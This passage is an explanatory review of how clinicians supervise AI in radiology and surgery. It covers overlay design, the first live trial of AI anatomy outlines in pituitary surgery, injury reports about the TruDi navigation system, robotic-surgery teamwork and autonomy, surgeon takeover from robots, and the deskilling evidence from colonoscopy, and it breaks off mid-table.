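Marks on request were no better on this measure, though they may have helped with cancers that the AI scored low. The published percentages imply nine such cancers, which the nine radiologists recalled in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and ten with marks shown immediately. The difference between the two ways of showing marks was not statistically significant. The test was also incomplete because radiologists saw the AI's risk category immediately in both versions, and Gommers notes that hiding the category might work better. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred marks on request, so a hospital that chose this design would be unlikely to meet much resistance.

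Outlines, unlike solid colour, let a surgeon see the tissue underneath. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but neither Marcus nor Hughes-Hallett showed that people notice more with outlines.

Guidance can also go on a second screen, which leaves the main view clear. But the surgeon has to look away from that view, and Marcus's results suggest that she may still miss things. For surgeons who wear transparent displays, Birlo, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, describe a compromise in which a correctly oriented model of the organ appears beside the real one instead of on top of it. They warn that even an accurate overlay could obstruct the surgeon's view and slow her response to bleeding. Their review of 91 articles found no large trials that could show that any of these displays benefits patients.

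The last option is a final look without graphics. None of the overlay experiments tested this, but the breast mass study gives some reason to think it could work, since nearly every radiologist found the mass when asked about a wider range of disease. The radiologist would therefore need a specific question to answer during the final look. She could hide the nodule marks and check a short list of other organs, though a colleague who had never seen the marks might do this better. Timing matters more in surgery. A surgeon removing a gallbladder would have to switch off the overlay and check the whole view before she clips and cuts the duct, because a check at the end of the operation would be too late to prevent the injury.

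## AI guidance during live operations

In one survey, surgeons rated AI that shows them the anatomy, as overlays do, as more useful than AI that advises them on what to do. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, showed 53 surgeons from 19 countries still images from robotic operations on the gullet and asked them to rate five functions from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). The surgeons gave the highest ratings to recognising anatomy (4.57) and detecting structures at risk (4.45), followed by answering questions about the picture (3.94), advising on decisions (3.51) and recognising the current step of the operation (3.36).

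Of the 53 participants, 42 had never used AI during an operation. Badaloni and colleagues also began recruiting at a course on keyhole surgery, which probably attracted people interested in new technology. A still image also leaves out the main difficulty of live guidance, which is keeping up with a moving scene.

### From the camera to the cut

A team at University College London (UCL) has built software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what happened when surgeons first used it on patients. In these operations, the surgeon works through the nose and opens the bone of the sella to reach the tumour. The two carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run close by on either side, and the surgeon may be able to recognise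 them only by the bulges they make in the bone.

A computer in the operating room analyses the camera's 24 frames a second. If an instrument passes in front of the sella, the surgeon remembers what is behind it, but the software has to work from an image with part of the sella missing. In London, instruments distorted the outline of the sella.

The software then segments the image. For every pixel, it calculates how probable each label is, such as sella, carotid artery or optic nerve, and picks the most probable. It learned to do this from 2,157 frames of 110 operations, which two trainee neurosurgeons had labelled by hand. A large tumour or an earlier operation can make a patient's anatomy look unlike any of those frames, which makes wrong labels more likely.

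Two frames that look the same to a person can differ slightly in brightness or focus, which may change the labels of pixels near a border and make the outline flicker. Developers can steady the outline by averaging several frames, but it then reacts more slowly when the camera moves, because an average over five frames includes one from a sixth of a second earlier.

The London system took 50 to 100 milliseconds to display a result after receiving a frame, a delay of roughly one or two frames. An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels up to 2 mm in that time. Developers can draw the outline on the frame it came from, which makes the whole picture slightly late, or on the newest frame, which keeps the picture current but may put the outline in the wrong place.

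In London, the AI's outline appeared on a second monitor, so the surgeon had to look away from her main view, match the outline to what she had just seen and decide whether to trust it. Even a perfectly accurate outline could make her miss something outside it, as other overlays have done in experiments.

The team tried to limit distraction by drawing outlines instead of filled areas and by keeping the overlay off until someone pressed a foot pedal. A second pedal displayed a confidence score for each structure, such as "Sella: 92%". In the group's survey, neurosurgeons had rated this kind of score almost as highly as a colour map of certainty.

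In *Enhanced Surgeons*, Davis, Yoo and colleagues (2023) asked 12 volunteers without surgical training to remove a marble "tumour" from a model liver with a keyhole instrument. Each did this three times with different overlays. Neither the overlay's colour nor its style (solid or wire mesh) significantly affected their speed, though experiments this small rarely settle which design is best. Practice mattered more, as first attempts averaged 66 seconds, compared with 42 seconds over all attempts. Only one volunteer noticed a black plastic spider the researchers had put in the scene. Everyone had an overlay, so the experiment cannot show whether the overlay made people miss the spider.

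### How good is an outline?

Before the London trial, Khan and colleagues tested the software on frames from 13 patients whose videos they had kept out of its training. They compared its outlines with hand-drawn ones. Recall is the share of a structure's pixels that the software marked. Precision is the share of the marked pixels that really belong to the structure. The Dice score measures how well the two areas match:

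Dice = 2 × overlap / (area the software marked + true area).

It is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the areas do not overlap. The last three rows of the table convert the percentages to pixels.

| | Sella | Carotid arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.0% | 13.6% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| Dice | 86.4% | 21.8% |
| Correctly marked, per 1,000 true pixels | 880 | 136 |
| Missed, per 1,000 true pixels | 120 | 864 |
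| Wrongly marked, per 1,000 true pixels | 159 | 114 |

The team had not fixed a pass mark in advance, but considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum, and the software scored well above that. An outline with a high Dice score can still be dangerously wrong, because the score counts every pixel equally. If the sella were a rectangle 12 mm wide and the software drew an outline of the right size 1.6 mm too far to one side, the Dice score would be about 87%, whether the extra strip covered harmless bone or an artery.

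The carotid figures are much worse, and an area without an outline could still lie over an artery. If arteries cover a tenth of a 10,000-pixel picture, a spot chosen at random has a 10% chance of lying over one. At the tested accuracy, the software would mark 250 pixels, 136 of them correctly. Of the 9,750 pixels left unmarked, 864 would lie over an artery. An unmarked spot would therefore have an 8.9% chance of lying over an artery, only slightly below the 10% chance without the software. A marked spot would have a 54% chance, so a carotid outline was worth taking seriously.

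A surgeon could not use the confidence score to detect the missed parts. The software calculated separate scores for the sella and the carotids by averaging the probabilities of the pixels it had labelled as each structure. If it labelled 250 carotid pixels with an average probability of 85%, the screen would show 85%, and the 864 missed pixels would not affect the score. If it labelled no carotid pixels, it would have none to average. If it labelled part of an artery as sella, those pixels would count towards the sella's score. Khan and colleagues intended the score to express the model's confidence in the displayed outline, not the outline's accuracy.

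The test figures come from an earlier version of the software than the surgeons used. After the test, the team retrained the software on all 110 patients, including the 13 used for testing, and then added each trial patient's video before the next deployment. The extra data probably helped, but the team had no test patients left to measure any improvement.

### Still images and simulators

The group had begun with an easier task than live surgery. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, asked 24 people to outline the sella on six still images. Each person then saw an earlier model's outline on top of their own and could revise theirs. The table gives Dice scores for how well their outlines matched the reference.

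| Six people in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% |

With AI, students matched the reference more closely than experts did, but this doesn't show that they understood the anatomy better. Students changed 25 of their 36 outlines after seeing the AI's, while experts changed only 14. The experts may have trusted the AI less, or drawn the border of the sella differently from the colleagues who made the reference. Even consultants disagree about that border. When two of them outlined the same 20 images, their Dice score was 85.2%, and for trainees it was 76.4%. The later model's score of 86.4% is therefore similar to the agreement between two consultants, although the images were different.

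AI made outlines worse on 22% of images for students and 17% for experts. These shares are approximate, because the paper counts more images with a changed score than with a changed outline. Everyone saw the AI's outline on their second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having another look. The researchers also picked frames with little blood or blurring, but surgeons cannot choose what they see during an operation.

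The group's simulated operations, which were closer to real surgery than the still images, also suggested that AI mostly helps the less experienced. Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* that the software narrowed the gap between novices and experts. But neurosurgeons in the simulator trial described earlier reported a higher workload with AI. In August 2026, Hudson and colleagues warned that little was known about how safe or reliable such software was in real operations.

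### The first eight patients

The first trial in patients appeared that October. A consultant and his team at a London hospital operated on eight people with pituitary tumours. The AI ran in six operations. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to restart properly because of a fault in its start-up settings, not in the AI.

The team used the overlay only right before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. At that point they normally check their position with scan-based navigation and a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow, so they had other ways to find the arteries.

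| Operation | What made the anatomy difficult | What the overlay did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large tumour | Drew the sella partly over a carotid artery |
| 4 | No tumour visible on MRI | Outlined the sella accurately but only the centre of the carotid bulge |
| 5 | Large tumour growing into the space beside the sella | Outlined both satisfactorily |
| 6 | Two previous operations | Outlined both only partly correctly, with a noticeable delay |
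| 7 | Returning tumour growing into the space beside the sella | Got the centre of the sella right (no artery was in view) |
| 8 | Giant tumour | Outlined the sella accurately and the carotids better than before |

The most serious error came in the first operation, when the software marked the sella, the "go" zone where the surgeon can open the bone, as extending over an artery that she must not touch. That version could label only the sella, not arteries. The team added carotid outlines for the fourth operation and kept expanding the training data. The new outlines also had problems, appearing where there was no artery, failing to appear where there was one, and flickering despite the smoothing.

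The sixth operation suggests that the overlay may do badly when previous surgery has removed the usual landmarks, which is when a surgeon would most like help. But the software found the centre of the sella in the seventh patient, whose tumour had also come back, and two patients are too few to establish a pattern.

Reviewers watched recordings of the operating room and found no significant distraction of the surgeon and no disruption of the team's work. Staff paid extra attention to the device during the first operation and again when the carotid outlines were new. The reviewers could have missed some distraction, because a surgeon who overlooks something while studying an outline may show no outward sign of it.

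Three surgeons and a nurse who used the system gave it median scores of 4.3 out of 7 for trust and 78 out of 100 for usability. Moderate trust seems sensible because the software had drawn a go zone over an artery. Judging whether that trust was calibrated would require knowing whether trust fell in the operations where the outlines were wrong, which can't be determined from the overall median.

Blinded assessors gave the surgical technique in the six AI operations an average of 27.2 out of 30, compared with 28.6 for the team's earlier operations. Something other than the AI, such as harder cases, probably explains the difference, because the two operations in which the AI failed to start averaged 27.

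No patient had a complication during the six operations. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if four in ten operations had complications, six in a row without any would happen about one time in 20. The trial also had no comparison group designed to test the AI's effect. The operating consultant was the paper's senior author and had checked some of the training labels, so he knew the software far better than most future users would.

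The team also used the overlay as a training aid, not as a basis for surgical decisions. The trial therefore shows that a hospital can run such software live and that one team found it tolerable, but not that it helps surgeons avoid arteries. Khan and colleagues followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical tests of AI. They acknowledge that they concentrated on the software's errors more than on whether it detected anything the surgeons had missed or improved a decision.

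### Gallbladder surgery

Few systems that label live video have reached a prospective clinical study. Khan and colleagues cite a review of surgical computer vision in which only 13 studies (12%) reported software fast enough for live use. They know of only a handful of early clinical studies, mostly in general surgery, including one of software that recognises nerves during bowel operations.

Two of these studies concern keyhole gallbladder removal. In 2023, Nakanuma and colleagues published J-SUMMIT-C-01, a prospective feasibility trial in Japan of software that identifies anatomical landmarks. In 2024, Mascagni and colleagues published an early clinical evaluation of real-time AI assistance. Such software is meant to help surgeons reach the "critical view of safety", the point at which they have freed the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver and see only two structures entering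 it, the cystic duct and its artery.

Software could be most useful before the surgeon has this view, while tissue still covers the ducts and she may already be working in the wrong place. Some models can recognise structures such as the common bile duct earlier in the operation than expert surgeons, according to Khan and colleagues' still-image study. But the task is harder in soft tissue than at the sella, which is bone and stays still until the surgeon opens it. A bile duct stretches and shifts whenever someone pulls on the gallbladder, so delay and flicker probably matter more.

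Feasibility trials test whether a system works in the operating room, but they are far too small to show whether it prevents injuries. If surgeons injured a major bile duct in 0.3% of operations and AI halved this rate, a randomised trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers will probably have to settle for outcomes that are easier to measure, such as how often surgeons reach the critical view. They would also need to check that the software had not led surgeons to accept a view that only looked complete.

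### Injury reports about a navigation system

Hospitals were using AI in another kind of surgical guidance years before the London trial. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that tracks the surgeon's instruments and displays their position on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to TruDi to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points.

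According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

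Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after carotid artery injuries and sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him. Fernihough's alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations, including whether he gave the warning.

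Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI with any of the alleged injuries. It says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The courts have so far dealt with access to evidence. In 2024, a Texas appeals court blocked Ralph's attempt to question Acclarent under oath before she sued, and Justice Walker (2024) wrote in *In re Acclarent, Inc* that the lower court had abused its discretion by allowing it. On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*. The lawsuit is probably Ralph's, because that court hears appeals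 from Dallas County, where she sued, while Fernihough's case is in federal court. The ruling did not find the company at fault or decide whether TruDi had caused an injury.

Reports to the FDA of problems with TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but they do not include the total number of operations in which surgeons used it. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident and none of another, and publicity about a device may prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored.

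Even an accurate count would not show which part of the system had failed. A navigation system can display an instrument in the wrong place because the tracking equipment has moved or because someone aligned the scan badly with the patient's head, and both can happen without AI. A software update that adds AI can also disturb functions that used to work. A surgeon who reports an error may be unable to tell these causes apart. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

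Investigators could learn more from a record of each operation. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, the information displayed and the team's response. Because the London team recorded the surgical video, the overlay and the operating room, it could document that an outline had covered an artery in an operation where the patient was unharmed.

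## Robotic surgery: awareness across the console, the team and the machine

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon works away from the operating table, whereas in keyhole surgery with an overlay or a navigation screen she stands next to her patient. With the da Vinci, the dominant surgical robot, she sits at a console with her head in a viewer that shows a magnified three-dimensional picture of the patient's organs. She uses hand controls and pedals to direct the robot's arms, which copy her hand movements and hold the camera and up to three instruments. An assistant and a scrub nurse stay at the table to swap instruments, load clips and clean the camera lens.

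The surgeon sees the inside of the abdomen better than anyone else, but can't see the parts of the robot's arms outside it. She can swing one arm into another, or into the assistant, without realising. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes such collisions as common. The team at the table can see the arms and the patient, but they have only a two-dimensional copy of the surgeon's view, and the arms sometimes block their line of sight.

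Many da Vinci models also give the surgeon no sense of touch, so she has to watch how the tissue deforms to judge how hard she is pulling. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a case in which a curved needle snagged on a port, the tube through which instruments enter the body. The surgeon could not feel the snag, and the needle broke off inside the patient. The team spent a long time searching for it.

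People talk more in robotic operations than in ordinary keyhole surgery because the surgeon can no longer see the team's glances and gestures. The most common communication problem is having to repeat a request, either because the team could not hear it or because nobody knew whom the surgeon was addressing. Directions can also be confusing because the surgeon's left may not be the assistant's left, a problem the team can avoid by naming a landmark, as in "towards the liver".

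### Twenty disruptions an hour

Koch, Quartucci and colleagues observed 61 robotic prostate removals at a German university hospital (*Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes*, 2023). They recorded 4,027 events that could distract someone or interrupt the work, or about one every three minutes.

| Cause | Disruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls, visitors, doors opening, small talk | 2,274 | 56% |
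| Teaching | 671 | 17% |
| Equipment faults and adjustments | 388 | 10% |
| Missing staff or supplies | 302 | 7% |
| Unheard or misunderstood requests | 176 | 4% |
| Discussing what to do next | 152 | 4% |
| The patient's condition or anatomy | 50 | 1% |
| The room, such as cables in the way | 14 | 0.3% |

Most of these events were minor. The observers judged that 349 clearly interrupted a task and three put the patient at high risk. Disruptions were most frequent before the surgeon sat down at the console. Problems with staff and supplies were more than three times as common then as during the robotic part of the operation.

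Koch and colleagues found no significant link between disruptions and complications, but their study was too small to show whether one exists. Only two patients had a complication during surgery, and five had one afterwards in hospital. The estimated odds of a complication after surgery were 4.3 times as high for each extra communication problem per hour, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a 21-fold increase.

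It did find that staff reported a higher workload when there were more equipment problems. Each additional problem per hour was associated with a 4.4-point rise in workload on a 100-point scale. Difficult cases may explain part of this, because operations with more patient-related disruptions also had more equipment problems.

Disruption counts from different studies are hard to compare. The workflow review cites a loss of 2.4 minutes per disruption. At that rate, the average of 66 disruptions in the German operations would have taken up 158 of their 192 minutes, so the earlier research behind the 2.4-minute figure probably counted only more serious events.

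Some interruptions are part of the nurses' job. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* lists machine alarms that need an immediate response, frequent instrument changes and requests to clean the camera lens. The cleaning requests may arise because the console's magnified picture makes small specks of dirt visible.

### Closed loops and idle hands

Closed-loop communication replaces some of the signals that the surgeon loses at the console. She makes a specific request to a named person, that person repeats it, and she confirms it. If she asks for a large clip on the third arm and the nurse repeats "second arm", she can correct the mistake before an instrument enters the patient. She also knows from the repetition that someone heard her, which at the operating table she might learn from a nod.

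In one study that the workflow review cites, only 47% of requests were complete, and the team acted faster on the complete ones. Another found that requests took a fifth as long when the team had anticipated them. Anticipation depends on projection, the third level of situational awareness, because the nurse must know where the operation is heading in order to have the next instrument ready. Teams whose members know each other well can therefore talk less, but a newcomer may not understand their shortcuts.

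Teams also rely on mutual monitoring, in which people watch their colleagues' work as well as their own. A hospital can make one person at the table responsible for warning of robotic arm collisions. This works only if that person is willing to interrupt the surgeon, and the assistant at the table is often the least experienced member of the team.

The assistant also has less to do in robotic surgery, because the surgeon moves the camera and holds tissue aside herself. The review warns that the attention of people at the table can drift into side conversations. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, except that the assistant monitors a colleague using a machine. Teaching is one way to keep the assistant engaged, but Koch and colleagues counted it as a disruption. A hospital that tried to eliminate every disruption could therefore make its assistants less alert.

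Some newer robots have open consoles, which don't enclose the surgeon's head in a viewer. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) associates open consoles with better teamwork, although the benefit depends on the team's experience. A closed viewer may help the surgeon concentrate by shutting out the rest of the room.

### Six levels of autonomy

If a robot moved the instruments by itself, the surgeon would have less to do. Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from one for self-driving cars.

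| Level | What the robot does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing on its own | Hand-held instruments |
| 1: assistance | Copies, steadies or guides the surgeon's movements | Da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under supervision | Experimental suction of blood |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Carries out a whole task while the surgeon stands ready to intervene | A few commercial robots |
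| 4: high autonomy | Carries out a planned procedure with little intervention | Bone milling and laser eye surgery, on some accounts |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without a human | None |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of cleared robots at autonomy level 1 and 6% at level 3. According to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, many spine robots hold a guide in position while the surgeon drills. These would also count as level 1.

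Researchers apply the scale inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, not level 1. *Surgery 4.0* gives level 4 to robots that mill bone for a joint implant. But the thoracic review reserves that level for robots that perform complete procedures, and milling is only one step of a joint replacement.

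The level is also a poor guide to how much the surgeon has to notice. Before a robot mills bone, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy. The bone is rigid, and the robot follows the plan. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, this automates the action but very little of the decision. A robot that operates on a gallbladder automates more of the decision because it has to locate the duct while the tissue moves and changes shape, so its supervisor has much more to check.

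Every participant in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* wanted the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the operating.

### Eight pig gallbladders

The best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery with AI involved gallbladder removal, the operation the man with the inflamed gallbladder needs. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders without a surgeon at the controls.

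The system described in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* consists of two neural networks. The first, a planner, analyses the five most recent camera images every three seconds and puts the next step into words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If it judges that something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network converts the instruction into about two seconds of arm movement. The researchers trained both on some 17 hours of demonstrations, including some in which they deliberately put the robot in a bad position and showed it how to recover.

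They then tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not encountered, all removed from the animals. It completed all 17 steps on each one without anyone correcting its movements, though people loaded clips and changed tools while it paused. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

Recovering from errors matters because small risks add up over a long task. A robot that completed each of 17 steps 95% of the time and could not recover from a failure would finish only 42% of operations. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In a video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. The planner chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but it could presumably issue another if the first did not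 work.

Eight successes are too few to establish reliability, as are the six London operations without complications. A robot that failed in three of every ten operations would still succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 attempts. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. The researchers also automated only the clipping and cutting, not the earlier dissection that exposes the duct. During that dissection, a surgeon may misidentify the anatomy and go on to cut the wrong duct.

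### From dead tissue to live rabbits

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes an earlier robot, STAR, that joined pieces of intestine in four living pigs under supervision and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. STAR depended on markers and on plans that engineers had programmed, whereas SRT-H learned from demonstrations.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul (2026) trained an AI on 849 recordings of a surgeon using ordinary keyhole instruments to remove rabbits' appendices or rehearse the removal. The AI then controlled two robotic arms, one of which cut with electric current, to operate on four other live rabbits. It completed the operation in three, taking between 15 and 34 seconds each time. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

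The robot could perform the movements, but it still relied on the surgeon for much of the comprehension. She placed the instruments, handed over control, and pressed a key to tell the AI which stage the operation had reached. Software was supposed to recognise the stage from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the control steps. In simulation, the AI reached the tissue and closed its instrument on it safely in 81% of runs when it received the correct stage, but in only 25% when a program trained on the demonstration videos estimated it.

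In the fourth rabbit, the handover failed because the surgeon passed control to the AI with one arm in an awkward position, and safety software stopped the arm before the AI could move it. She finished the operation by hand. The AI controlled the instruments for only about 66 seconds in the other three rabbits combined, so the experiment could not show whether a surgeon stays attentive through an hour of supervision.

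Another recent system was less reliable. *ProCut* (2026) reports ten attempts to cut real tissue with an electrosurgical robot. Five succeeded, and in two more the robot recovered by estimating how its cut had deviated from the plan. Two attempts failed because the software misidentified part of the image, and one because it misjudged the cut.

### Taking over from a robot

When a supervised robot fails, someone has to notice the failure, understand the situation, take back control and act. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, lists transferring control safely mid-task as an unsolved problem.

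Either the surgeon watches for failures and decides when to step in, or the robot asks for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that watching places a large burden on the surgeon, who has to predict what the robot will do next. Experience may not make her quicker to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which did not involve surgery, experienced supervisors intervened later than novices because they gave the robot time to solve its own problems. A surgeon used to SRT-H would have good reason to wait too, since an error the robot is about to correct can look just like one it won't correct.

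A robot must detect its own failures to request help. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tested failure detection on a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, the software detected at least 99.3% of failures in advance. On a physical model, the predicted risk also rose before failures, but it often crossed the warning threshold during successful runs.

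**Understanding the situation.** The surgeon needs to know which step the robot was on, what it is holding and whether it has finished closing a clip. SRT-H's written instructions could help if the console displayed them, but they describe what the robot should be doing, which may differ from what it has done. The team at the table could tell her about the arms outside her view.

To regain control, the surgeon has to stop the robot, take hold of the controls and match their position to instruments that have moved without her. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), operators needed 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping an industrial robot to controlling it by hand. During surgery, that delay may be too long if a vessel is bleeding.

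The robot must stop at once, because at 50 mm per second, the speed limit in the rabbit experiment, an instrument would travel 15 cm in three seconds. But neither stopping nor withdrawing the instrument makes every situation safe. If the robot is holding a torn vessel closed, letting go could restart the bleeding.

Controlling a robot does not guarantee awareness of what it is doing. One of the 20 bolting trials failed because the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice. A surgeon who cannot see her robot's arms outside the patient could also miss a collision between them while concentrating on an emergency inside.

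Nobody appears to have published a takeover time from a simulated operation. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that studies in this field rarely test handovers. In the closest experiment, *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025), 15 drivers used a da Vinci surgical console to control a simulated car. They typed a text message with their heads outside the console's viewer while the car drove itself. An alarm then gave them control three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, who in some runs was safely on the pavement.

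The same paper cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for driving without an immediate hazard. A hospital cannot use these figures to estimate how long a surgeon needs to understand a half-finished dissection. A useful surgical test would measure the time until the surgeon's first correct action, because she could touch the controls quickly and still not know what to do.

### Watching the surgeon

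A robot could time its help better if it could detect when the surgeon was overloaded. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a system that estimated workload from eye movements and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The estimates were 80% accurate, and the robot removed blood when the estimated workload was high. People finished the surgical task faster and found it less mentally demanding with the assistant than when they controlled the suction tool themselves. This comparison shows that help with suction is useful, but it does not show whether using brain signals is better than starting suction whenever the camera detects blood.

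An accuracy of 80% also allows many false alarms. If the surgeon is overloaded in 10 of 100 moments and the system classifies 80% of both overloaded and normal moments correctly, it would start the suction 26 times, but only eight of those would be during overload. Unneeded suction may do little harm, but a robot that took over part of the operation on such evidence could be dangerous.

Other signals have their own problems. Agarwal, Ang and Wong explain that the time between heartbeats varies less under stress, but caffeine, alcohol and talking also affect this measure. EEG is better at distinguishing the sources of mental load, but some headsets are uncomfortable, cause headaches or lose contact. The review reports that EEG has 100% sensitivity for mental demand, which means little without the false-alarm rate. None of these signals can show whether the surgeon has understood the situation,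 because a surgeon who has not noticed bleeding may be as calm as one who has everything under control.

Hospitals can also record the whole room and use software to analyse the team. The software may do badly in a new setting, as the stage-recognition program did in the rabbit experiment. It would also have to distinguish harmful interruptions from useful warnings, which is not possible just by counting conversations.

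Recording raises objections even if the software is accurate. People may behave differently when someone is watching, so Koch's team spent about 200 hours on pilot observations, partly to let staff get used to the observers. They also asked everyone in the operating room for consent before each session. Staff would find it harder to refuse a permanent recording system. A nurse who fears that her employer will use the recording against her may hesitate to admit that she misheard a request, and a surgeon's heart data could reveal stress or illness unrelated to the operation. Lawyers might also want the workload readings from the minutes before an injury, although a high reading would not show that the surgeon had made a mistake. Before switching on the cameras, hospitals would therefore need to decide who can see the data, how long to keep them and whether managers can use them for discipline.

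## Loss of skill and training to supervise AI

To take over from a robot or correct an AI, surgeons and radiologists must still be able to operate and read scans themselves. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation would erode such skills. Medical educators now distinguish deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, terms found in Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) defines deskilling as losing an ability, never-skilling as failing to develop it, and mis-skilling as learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool.

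A deskilled radiologist once found nodules reliably by herself, but after years of looking mainly at the software's marks, she misses more of the nodules it leaves unmarked. She still knows what a thorough search involves, so practice may restore the skill. Her hospital can also detect the loss by comparing her current results with her earlier ones.

A radiologist who never learned to work without AI has no earlier results to compare, and her work may look fine for as long as the software works. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that, for trainees who examine the bowel with AI, the software could be a crutch that hides their deficiencies until someone takes it away.

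Mis-skilling is the hardest to detect. If a trainee learns what nodules look like from the marks of software that rarely flags faint, hazy ones, she will overlook them too, and her agreement with the software will look like confirmation that both are right.

An ordinary exam might not reveal whether a radiologist can catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and two radiologists each find 80 of the 100 unaided. One makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, so she finds about eight of the ten it misses. The other learned from the AI and finds only two of those ten, but 78 of the remaining 90. Both score 80%, but the second is a much weaker check on the AI.

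### Four Polish clinics

The closest clinical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw boxes around suspicious spots on the live video. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, is a standard measure of skill because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

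*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

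| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

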